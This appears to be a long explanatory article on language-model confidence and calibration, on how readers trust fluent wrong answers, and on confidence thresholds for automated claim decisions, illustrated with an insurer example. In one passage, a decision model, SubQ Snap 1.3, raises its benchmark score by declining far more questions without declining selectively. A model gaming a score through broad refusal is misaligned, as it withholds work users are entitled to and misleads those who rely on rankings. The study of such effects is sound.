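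To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the part of the calculation that carries information from the subject's name to the answer, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error *associated* with the subject if the change was greater than the average for right answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. In Llama 3, detectors separated unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69, where guessing would score 0.5.

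Training the model to decline questions had similar limits. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of questions of that kind, but after training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of questions of that kind. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and only indirectly whether the answer is true.

In Llama 3, associated errors made up 16% of all errors, but they were far more common for well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the most views on Wikipedia, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about three in ten errors would be hard to detect. Among the least viewed, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated. A test made up mostly of obscure subjects could therefore overstate how well a detector works in ordinary use, where people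 ask about famous subjects more often.

Whether an error counts as associated depends on a chosen cut-off, and the sorting method partly selects for errors that resemble right answers. But the researchers found the same resemblance when they interfered with other parts of the calculation.

### Right answers that lose

Sometimes the activations contain traces of the right answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions from PopQA. They checked whether, in the middle layers, the first token of the right answer scored higher than those of up to eight other answers of the same kind, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace. It did in a substantial fraction of the failures, even though the model then chose another token.

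At the last layer, the outcome depends on the margin between the score $z_a$ of the right token and the score $z_b$ of its strongest rival:

$$M = z_a - z_b$$

The right token wins if its margin over its rivals is positive. A rival may start ahead because it is a common word. Ruscio and Thompson took cases where the models had failed and raised the support for the right token to the level typical of each model's successes. In most of the models, the right token then won in more than half of these cases. Most of the full answers were still wrong because the models continued with incorrect tokens.

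The insurer can't use this as a warning system, because the researchers had to know the right answer to look for it. Traces of "30 days" in the middle layers mean little to someone who doesn't know which deadline to search for. For some facts, changing the prompt's layout or instructions was enough to make the model give the right answer, so how the insurer's software words its prompts may determine whether some answers are right.

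### Asking a model how sure it is

Most users can't attach a probe, but they can ask the model how confident it is. Models report more confidence in an answer that appears to be their own, and the size of this effect depends on how one asks. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question, using the "True" test, a percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how many points higher the model's confidence was when an option was in the assistant's turn instead of the user's.

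| Way of asking | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options were in the assistant's turn, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. A total of 315% means an average of 79% per option, although only a quarter of the options were right. When the options were in the user's turn, the totals were lower, at 135% to 243%, but still too high.

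Many of the model's "own" answers in this experiment were therefore options it would not have chosen. The effect also appeared on questions without listed options, where it raised stated percentages by about 10 points in school mathematics and 16.5 in general knowledge. These increases don't reflect accuracy, since moving an answer from one speaker to another doesn't change whether it is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give.

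### Confidence that doesn't track errors

Subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence score would fix overconfidence if higher scores went with better answers, but in one recent test they mostly did not. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Lee gave six models three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?", written by people aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence from 0 to 100.

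Lee chose the texts because they go against stereotypes. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal and hedged answer, while the 45-year-old wrote about ice hockey tickets. The table's first two columns of figures come from prompts that gave no background, where guessing would score 33%. The correlation between confidence and correctness also includes three other versions of the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Correlation |
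|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

Only Claude Fable 5 was reliably more confident when it was right, and its correlation was very weak, at 0.119, which accounts for about 1.4% of the variation. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. For the other two models, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. DeepSeek V4 gave nearly the same confidence figure every time, so the figure could reveal little about whether an answer was right.

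GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within about a point of its accuracy, so a user could estimate from it how often the model was right on this task. But the model was no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so its confidence couldn't help the user decide which answers to check. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 27 points, so not all models are overconfident.

Three texts on one topic are a narrow basis for general conclusions. The choice of texts may even have produced some of the negative correlations, because a model that relied more on the stereotype would be both more confident and more often wrong. In Kumaran's tests on ordinary factual questions, the percentages that the four models stated did separate right answers from wrong ones, but only slightly to moderately well.

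Lee also told the models the correct ages and asked what had led to their choices. DeepSeek V4 used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, but it had been the least accurate and the most confident. So a perceptive explanation of an error is weak evidence that the model's next answer will be better.

### When asking helps

Asking for a percentage does improve calibration in some settings. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' own results, stated percentages were less well calibrated than the "True" test, with expected calibration errors of 0.61 and 0.29, averaged over the six post-trained models in the chat format. These errors cover all four options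 of each question, so they aren't comparable with errors for a model's chosen answer. The two findings don't directly conflict, because the "True" test is a different measure from the answer's own probability.

Asking a model to rate every possible answer may reveal more doubt than asking for a single figure. In another version of the task, Lee had the models divide 100% among the three writers. If DeepSeek V4 had given 88% to one writer and split the rest evenly, the entropy would have been about 0.65 bits. Its answers averaged 1.11 bits, roughly what a division of 72%, 18% and 10% would give. The writer it rated most likely was correct only 18% of the time, so the model was still far too confident. The insurer could likewise ask its assistant to rate several possible deadlines instead of only the one it gave.

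Longer reasoning can also help, but the benefit seems to depend on training. Damani and colleagues rewarded one model for honest confidence. Having that model analyse its uncertainty first removed most of its remaining calibration error, but doing the same with the model trained with the usual reward made little difference. Telling an ordinary assistant to think carefully about its confidence may therefore achieve little.

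### Different answers on different days

Words such as "probably" would be most useful on answers that a model is likely to change. If the insurer's assistant answers "30 days" six times in ten and "14 days" the other four, "probably 30 days" describes its behaviour more fairly than a flat "30 days", which leaves out the alternative. Zhang and colleagues found a weak link between models' confidence ratings and the probabilities of their answers, which suggests that hedging would often miss such cases.

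Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked for such variation by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff assessed the repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged whether the answers stayed materially the same and, separately, whether the chatbots communicated uncertainty.

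Many of the answers were accurate, and the models were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases. In one, a model abandoned a coherent answer. Other errors were more consistent. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Asking again might not expose these mistakes, because the same caveat could be missing each time.

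The Open Data Institute tested 11 models on questions that citizens might ask about UK public services. It found high variance and concluded that the models were inconsistent and hard to rely on.

In August 2026, Full Fact reported on a separate trial in which chatbots answered questions about false claims circulating online. The charity counted 39 major errors in five months. For instance, most of the models it tested said that an AI-generated image of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept giving wrong answers. Corrections that cite a new article probably come from new information rather than from any doubt in the original answer, so asking ten times on the first day might have produced the same mistake each time.

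## How people judge fluent wrong answers

The customer who reads "You must report the damage within 14 days. I am 95% certain of this" can't see the model's token probabilities or activations. Unless she looks up her policy, she can judge the answer only by its wording, and she will probably treat that wording much as she would a person's.

### Firm answers from clerks and from models

Suppose she phones the insurer instead. A clerk who knows the deadline usually gives it at once, while one who doesn't know is more likely to pause, hedge or go and check. The clerk's manner is therefore evidence. Its strength depends on how much more often clerks sound firm when they are right than when they are wrong:

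$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{firm})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{firm})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{firm}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{firm}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose clerks give the right deadline 80% of the time, and sound firm in 90% of their right answers and 30% of their wrong ones. Right answers are then three times as likely as wrong ones to sound firm, so hearing a firm answer raises the odds that it is right from 4:1 to 12:1. A firm answer is right 92% of the time, and a hesitant one only 36%.

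Suppose an assistant is also right 80% of the time but sounds firm in every answer. Its tone doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a firm answer has an 80% chance of being right. A customer who relies on her experience with clerks will estimate that chance at 92%. The gap grows as questions get harder. If the clerk and the assistant are each right only half the time, the clerk's firm answers are right 75% of the time and the assistant's 50%.

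The figures are invented, and real clerks may be less informative, since people are poor judges of their own certainty. But people usually struggle to talk fluently and in detail about a subject they know nothing about, and language models don't. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), coherent language and a confident tone can create an illusion of competence. References can also raise trust even when they are irrelevant or made up, though trust typically falls once someone checks them.

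Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes how Claude, asked to summarise a paper about poetry workshops on environmental change, reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper had not studied memory. Illingworth noticed the error only through having written the paper, and points out that a figure like 27% makes a sentence seem as if someone has checked it. The insurer's "14 days" is similarly precise.

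Clear writing doesn't always make a source seem more expert. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), readers found model-written texts clearer and slightly more engaging than human-written ones, but rated the two about equally for competence and trustworthiness. Perhaps both were fluent enough that the difference in clarity didn't affect those ratings.

A chatbot's tone can also affect how much people trust it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar suggests that a reply to a person's exact question seems tailored to them. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) similarly reports that a warm tone made people agree more often with a chatbot's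 wrong answers.

### What readers can tell from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. They used multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2, and trivia questions for a small version of GPT-4o. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Participants could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers measured from the probabilities it gave the options or, for trivia, from the "True" test described earlier.

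The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5).

| Model | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, so most of the information in the probabilities was either missing from the explanations or too subtle for them to notice. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have been too trusting. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers were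 so poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Readers also couldn't make up for this with their own knowledge. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also answered the questions themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, 33% of their answers were right, compared with 39% of the model's.

A second set of experiments varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with the longest explanations and 0.57 with none. If the insurer's assistant added a paragraph on why prompt reporting matters, customers would probably find "14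 days" more believable, even though the paragraph would not be evidence for that answer.

### Wording matched to the model's probability

In the same experiments, each explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. Readers' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty, for all three models and both types of question. People therefore notice verbal hedges and interpret them in the right direction.

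Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence $p$. They set two cut-offs, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and kept only the ratings where the wording happened to follow this rule:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases}\text{"not sure"} & p \le \theta_1\\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2\\ \text{"sure"} & p > \theta_2\end{cases}$$

For all three models, readers' confidence in the remaining ratings was closer to the model's accuracy than it had been with the model's ordinary explanations. It also separated right answers from wrong ones better.

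This was a simulation, because every participant had seen a mix of matched and mismatched wording. People who used a consistently matched assistant might learn to give its hedges more weight, or might stop noticing them. The method would also fail when post-trained models are confidently wrong, because the rule would put "I am sure" in front of those answers.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

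A reader can also decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test how AI advice affects this decision. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

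The researchers wanted the AI to be wrong, so they chose questions about details that seldom appear in online text. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, answered many correctly, but all those tested failed on the hardest one.

In the first experiment, people without AI advice withheld 36% of their answers, and people who could ask the model withheld 6%. The model sometimes failed to reply, so the second experiment used wrong answers it had given earlier. People then withheld 44% of their answers without advice and 3% with it. The remaining experiments also varied whether people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for withholding. In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically.

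| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Withheld, no AI | Withheld, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with AI advice, so some people who would have been right on their own must have adopted the model's wrong answers instead. This is unusual, because people normally give too little weight to advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion.

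Only the third experiment measured confidence. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI advice and 75.9 for those with it. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) combines this rise with the falls from 44% to 3% and from 27% to 9%, but no single experiment produced all three results.

Payment made people ask for AI advice somewhat less often, and those with access to it gave more right answers. In the fourth experiment, people asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Payment had no clear effect on how often people withheld an answer in the third experiment. In the last two experiments, where a reminder of the payment rule came with every question, it raised the share of answers withheld by about six percentage points among people with AI advice, but they still withheld far fewer than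 people without it. Under the payment rule, the results of the fifth experiment work out to an average loss over the six questions of about 39 cents with AI advice and 4 cents without it.

The payment rule is equivalent to a one-point penalty for wrong answers in a language model test, so answering raises expected pay only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the third experiment, paid participants who received AI advice had an average confidence of 73.5. Most therefore had no reason, by their own estimate, to withhold an answer, and the penalty did little to stop them from answering, just as it does little to stop an overconfident model.

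The study's design caused the fall in accuracy, so the fall doesn't show how accurate people are with AI advice in general. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who said "I don't know" less often can't have been sensibly relying on the AI, because its advice was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that, and if chatbots had usually been right when they asked about films before, relying on one here was a reasonable mistake. Nobody has yet tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the advice is usually right. Answering more often might be an improvement in that case.

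The experiments also compared advice with no advice, rather than fluent advice with clumsy advice. Marcoccia and colleagues think that fluency may lower the level of knowledge at which people feel ready to answer, but they also suggest that people may trust the AI or feel they risk less by committing to an answer that is already available. The researchers also counted a tentative guess such as "green?" as an answer, so some participants may have kept doubts that the measure did not capture.

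### The case for showing doubt

Suppose the assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right, and now hedges on 15 of its 20 wrong answers and 20 of its 80 right ones. This gives an AUROC of 0.75, about the same as GPT-3.5's probabilities achieved. Of the 65 answers without a hedge, 60 (92%) are right. The assistant's firm tone would then be as informative as the clerks' in the earlier example, and a customer would be right to judge it as she judges clerks.

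The wording of a hedge affects how much people rely on wrong answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced this reliance more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..."

A general warning that AI can make mistakes can't help customers pick out the wrong answers, because it applies equally to every answer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), risk warnings reduced people's trust in language models for health information but had no significant effect on their confidence in their decisions to rely on a model, which remained fairly high. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. A customer may say she trusts chatbots less but still rely on the date one gave her for reporting a burst pipe, and she could miss the real deadline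 as a result.

### The case against it

In this example, 20 of the 35 hedged answers are right. If customers ignore every hedged answer, they avoid 15 errors but also lose those 20 right answers. If they phone the insurer about each one instead, they spend time on 35 calls but catch the 15 errors and keep the 20 right answers. Hedging is therefore most useful when answers are quick to check.

Results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that hedging reduces trust in right answers. The researchers added "I am not sure" to answers regardless of whether they were right, and the phrase lowered readers' confidence. Readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones themselves, so right answers probably lost nearly as much trust as wrong ones. An assistant that hedged everything to avoid blame would have the same effect.

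More detailed signs of doubt can increase people's agreement with a model. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. Some people saw only the answers. Others also saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or darker shading on words to which the model had assigned lower probability. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

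Shading the words made people agree with the model more often. This may be because most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict and so stay pale, even when the answer is wrong. The single score and the diagram didn't increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also led people to check other sources less.

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that the medical questions may have been too hard. The scores may also have been at fault, because the researchers did not select them for quality and such scores often indicate high confidence even when an answer is wrong. The experiment is therefore a fair test of current displays, but it does not show whether more accurate ones would help.

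How much a hedge helps also depends on whether its reader checks the answer. Yazan and colleagues found that some people always check a chatbot's answers and others never do, even with fact-checking tools available. A hedge can add little for the first group and may do nothing for the second. More encouragingly, Liao and Sundar found that a verification website helped people become more sceptical.

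The insurer could show the relevant page of the customer's policy beside the assistant's answer, so that she could check the deadline in seconds. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but also that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer. A link labelled "policy terms" might make "14 days" more convincing to a customer who doesn't open it, but if the clause were on the screen, she could see that it says 30 days.

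## Confidence thresholds in automated decisions

A customer who sees the policy clause beside the assistant's answer can correct the answer herself, but when the insurer's classifier decides a claim, the payment or refusal may go out before anyone has looked at it. The usual safeguard is a confidence threshold, a level of confidence above which a system acts on an output without human review. The software carries out decisions whose confidence is above the threshold, and a clerk handles the rest.

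### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a review costs the insurer £20 and a wrong decision costs £400. If a decision has a probability $p$ of being right, acting on it without review costs an average of $(1-p) \times £400$. If clerks always reach the right answer, the insurer should skip the review when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}} < C_{\text{review}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

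Here the threshold is $1 - 20/400 = 0.95$. At a confidence of 0.97, errors cost an average of £12 per decision, so a £20 review isn't worthwhile. At 0.90, they cost £40, so a review is worthwhile.

Refusals and payments may need different thresholds. If a wrong refusal costs £1,000 and a wrong payment costs £200, the thresholds are 0.98 for refusals and 0.90 for payments. An insurer will set the threshold for refusals too low if it counts only its own costs and not the harm to a family whose valid claim it refuses.

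Clerks also make mistakes. If they miss a fraction $m$ of the model's errors, a review prevents fewer losses and the threshold becomes

$$p > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{(1-m)\,C_{\text{error}}}$$

If reviewers miss half the errors, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.90. When reviews are this poor, the insurer saves money by reviewing fewer decisions, although it might do better to improve the reviews.

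Many users never do this calculation and keep the default threshold of 0.50 without checking it. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) discusses this problem for decision models, which choose from a fixed set of options and return a probability for each. In Saha's example, a model gives every faulty case a score of 0.40 and every sound one 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate them perfectly, but the default would catch no faults. Saha recommends choosing the threshold on some labelled examples and testing it on others. Unlike the cost formula, this method doesn't assume that a confidence of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being right.

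### Errors above the threshold

That assumption can fail badly after post-training. Huang and colleagues found that post-training multiplies confident errors on factual questions. They also counted the right answers at each level of confidence, which gives the error rate among the answers that a threshold of 0.95 would accept.

| Model | Accepted, base | Share wrong | Accepted, post-trained | Share wrong |
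|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 3.9% | 5,499 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 2.6% | 6,908 | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 2.6% | 5,592 | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 3.2% | 5,326 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 3.7% | 8,788 | 23.5% |

At the insurer's prices, accepting answers without review saves money only if fewer than 5% of them are wrong. The threshold meets this condition for the base version of Mistral-7B, whose 97 accepted errors would cost £38,800, compared with £49,500 to review all 2,475 accepted answers. The post-trained version's 1,366 accepted errors would cost £546,400, about five times the £109,980 needed to review all 5,499 accepted answers.

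These were difficult factual questions, and a model deciding routine claims would probably make fewer errors. The confidence measure was also an average over tokens, which wasn't designed to estimate the probability that an answer is right. But if a company set its threshold using the base model and then switched to the post-trained one, the share of questions it could answer automatically would rise from 11% to 25%, which would look like an improvement if the company didn't have the correct answers to compare.

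### What the review log shows

Reviewers see only the answers below the threshold. They would see 19,781 answers from the base version of Mistral-7B, 53% of them wrong, and 16,730 from the post-trained version, 69% of them wrong. The error rate among the accepted answers rose sixfold between the two versions, but a manager reading the review log would conclude that the threshold had become better at picking out bad answers, because reviewers were correcting a larger share of what they saw.

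Only something outside the review process, such as a complaint, can expose accepted errors. Complaints are a skewed sample of these errors, because a customer whose invalid claim the insurer paid has no reason to complain, and one who received a confident refusal may believe it. If the insurer later retrains the model on its own database, the undetected errors become training labels.

### New kinds of claim

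A classifier with two options has to divide its probability between them even when a claim resembles nothing in its training data. Suppose a simple model calculates its score for "refuse" from the number of weeks $x$ that a leak went unreported:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma(0.5x - 2)$$

This gives 50% at four weeks and 88% at eight. If no leak in the files went unreported for longer than eight weeks, the formula still gives a result for later reports, such as 99.97% at 20 weeks. The insurer might then start covering holiday homes, where owners often discover leaks late and the policy allows for it. The model would refuse those claims more confidently than any in the files because they are further from the boundary between the two answers, even though the files contain no similar claims to support the decision.

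Raising the threshold wouldn't help much when the model's confidence is 99.97%. The insurer would need to check separately how closely a new claim resembles past ones, or send every claim under a new policy to a clerk for the first few months. Post-trained language models can also make confident errors about unfamiliar names and other obscure subjects.

### Wrong labels and who bears the mistakes

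With postcodes, the insurer's model predicts payment for northern leak claims with 98% confidence and refusal for southern ones with 97%. Both figures are above the 95% threshold, so the system would decide all 10,000 claims without review. Without postcodes, the model's confidence would be 60%, and all the claims would go to clerks. Adding postcodes therefore keeps people from seeing that the two offices disagree.

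Even when labelling errors are scattered, nobody can tell which individuals will receive the wrong decisions. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues studied this in *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise* (2025), using five sets of medical records, including data on lung cancer and hospital deaths. They treated the original labels as true, then changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive ones to negative. They trained models on the altered data, either ignoring the errors or using a standard correction for the known error rate.

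A prediction is called regretful if the recorded label gives the wrong impression of whether the prediction is correct. For example, a model might predict that a patient with cancer is healthy, and a wrong label might appear to confirm it. When 40% of the positive labels were changed, correcting for the wrong labels lowered a simple model's error rate on the mortality data from 33.2% to 19.4%, but the share of regretful predictions stayed at 19.5%. By definition, every wrong label makes one prediction regretful, whatever the model predicts.

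In the lung cancer data, the correction still reduced the share of predictions that looked right but were wrong from 23.4% to 11.3%. The other regretful predictions looked wrong but were right. These are less dangerous, though they could lead a doctor to ignore good advice.

Nagaraj and colleagues describe patients as subject to a "lottery of mistakes". When only 5% of positive labels were changed to negative, more than half of the cases in every dataset were exposed to this lottery, though each exposed patient had only about a 5% chance of having a wrong label. About half the patients in each dataset originally had a positive label, so the changed labels made up about $0.025/0.525 \approx 5\%$ of all negative labels. Any patient with a negative label could have been one of those changed, but nobody with a positive label was exposed. Similarly, if an insurer's clerks sometimes refused valid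 claims but never paid invalid ones, only customers with recorded refusals could have had their claims decided wrongly.

To find the riskiest cases, Nagaraj and colleagues generated many versions of the data, each with a different set of labels that might have been wrong. They trained a model on each version and counted, for each case, how often the prediction conflicted with the assumed true label. In one dataset with 20% of the positive labels changed, they let the system decline the 40% of cases with the highest counts. This lowered the error on the rest by 6.6% compared with declining the cases where the model's probability was lowest. The method needs a good estimate of how often labels are wrong. It also assumes that each label is more likely right than wrong, and that assumption may not hold for the southern office.

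### Chains of steps

Processing a single claim often takes several automated steps. One model reads the date of a leak from a scanned letter, another checks whether the customer reported it within 30 days, and a third writes the refusal. Suppose the first model reads "2 May" as "2 March". The second then correctly calculates that more than 30 days had passed, with 99.9% confidence. That figure applies only to the calculation and doesn't account for the possibility that the date was misread.

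If a decision takes five steps, each may have a 97% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were. Every step then passes a threshold of 0.95, but the chance that all five are right is $0.97^5 \approx 86\%$. Each step would need about a 99% chance of being right for the whole chain to reach 95%.

Small errors add up quickly when a document requires many answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on 1,500 private business documents, such as invoices and CVs, with five decisions to make and ten facts to extract for each. The decision model Drex Max v1.1 got 97% of individual answers right, but it got all 15 right on only 63% of documents, almost exactly $0.97^{15}$. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model, got 99% of individual answers right and all 15 right on 92% of documents. The questions about a document don't depend on one another, so the test measures how errors accumulate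 but not how one error causes another.

An AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out a series of steps, can also predict whether its final result is right. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how useful such predictions are for deciding which results people should review. They gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about patients' records. One type of question is whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the time of the scan, work out the patient's normal blood values, compare later results and apply a clinical standard. It then gives a verdict and states its confidence.

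Their procedure looks for the cheapest review policy that meets a chosen level of reliability. If $C(\pi)$ is the average cost under policy $\pi$, $R(\pi)$ the share of cases that end up right, and $Y$ the target, it solves

$$\min_{\pi}\, C(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad R(\pi) \ge Y$$

A confidence threshold can work by luck on the cases used to choose it. Freezing the decision policy and testing it on a different set of cases guards against this.

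GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. This difference, which a ranking by accuracy would not show, suggests that Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

Both review rates are surprisingly high. If perfect reviewers checked a random 12% of GPT-5.4's cases, they would raise its accuracy to 76% on average. Much of the extra reviewing presumably provides the margin needed to show statistically that the system meets the target on new cases, and some may allow for reviewers' mistakes. Using the agents' confidence doesn't seem to have been a very efficient way to find their errors.

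### The Decision Index

The document test is one of six in the Artificial Analysis Decision Index, which ranks decision models for this kind of automation. The others cover workplace judgements, choosing software tools, factual knowledge, difficult academic questions and consistency under rewording. Decision models are popular because they are fast and cheap. In November 2026, Drex Max cost 102 dollars per million tasks, compared with 1,530 dollars for GPT-6 Luna, a language model that scored about three points higher.

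Five of the six tests use a Decision Score. If $p$ is the model's probability for its chosen answer, and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question scores

$$50\,\bigl(1 + c - (p-c)^2\bigr)$$

A right answer at 90% confidence scores 99.5 and a wrong one 9.5. At 50% confidence, the scores are 87.5 and 37.5. According to Artificial Analysis, this is the average payoff over all possible thresholds. To see why, suppose that at threshold $t$ a right answer earns $2(1-t)$, a wrong one loses $2t$, and a case sent to a person earns nothing. The penalty for an error is then $t/(1-t)$ times the gain from a right answer, as in the proposal by Kalai and colleagues for tests that penalise guessing. The model answers whenever $t$ is below $p$, so its average payoff is

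$$\int_0^p 2(c-t)\,dt = 2cp - p^2 = c - (p-c)^2$$

The last step works because $c$ is either 0 or 1. Damani and colleagues also used the result as a reward to train models to state their confidence honestly. Under this reward, a model scores best by reporting its true chance of being right.

Calibration can change how models rank. On the document test, Clef got every answer right on 36% of documents and Celeris-1.1 on 24%, but their Decision Scores were equal because Celeris's probabilities matched its results more closely. In the consistency test, Clef chose the same answer on only 67% of questions when the evaluators reordered the options, renamed them or turned a question into its negative. If the insurer used such a model, rewording its claims form could change which claimants it pays.

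In December 2026, SubQ Snap 1.3 led the decision models on version 2.1 of the Decision Index with 77 points, one ahead of two rivals. Part of its improvement over Snap 1.2 came from declining more questions. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) reports that the model attempted 22% of the academic questions, down from 50%, and answered 2% of all the academic questions correctly, down from 9%. Wrong answers fell from about 41% of these questions to 20%. But the share of attempted questions that it got right also fell, from about 18% to 9%, so the new version was not selectively declining the questions it would have got wrong.

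Averaging over all thresholds makes the index fair to users with different costs, but the insurer has only one threshold. A wrong answer at 80% confidence scores 18 points, and one at 96% scores about 4. The first costs the insurer £20, because a clerk corrects it, and the second costs £400. Before buying a high-scoring model, the insurer should measure the error rate above its own threshold.

### Michigan's fraud system

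Automatic decisions can do serious harm when nobody checks the accepted cases. STPP (2024), a technology policy programme at the University of Michigan, reports that the state's unemployment agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Its computer system, MiDAS, had an error rate of up to 93%. The people affected later won a settlement of 20 million dollars.

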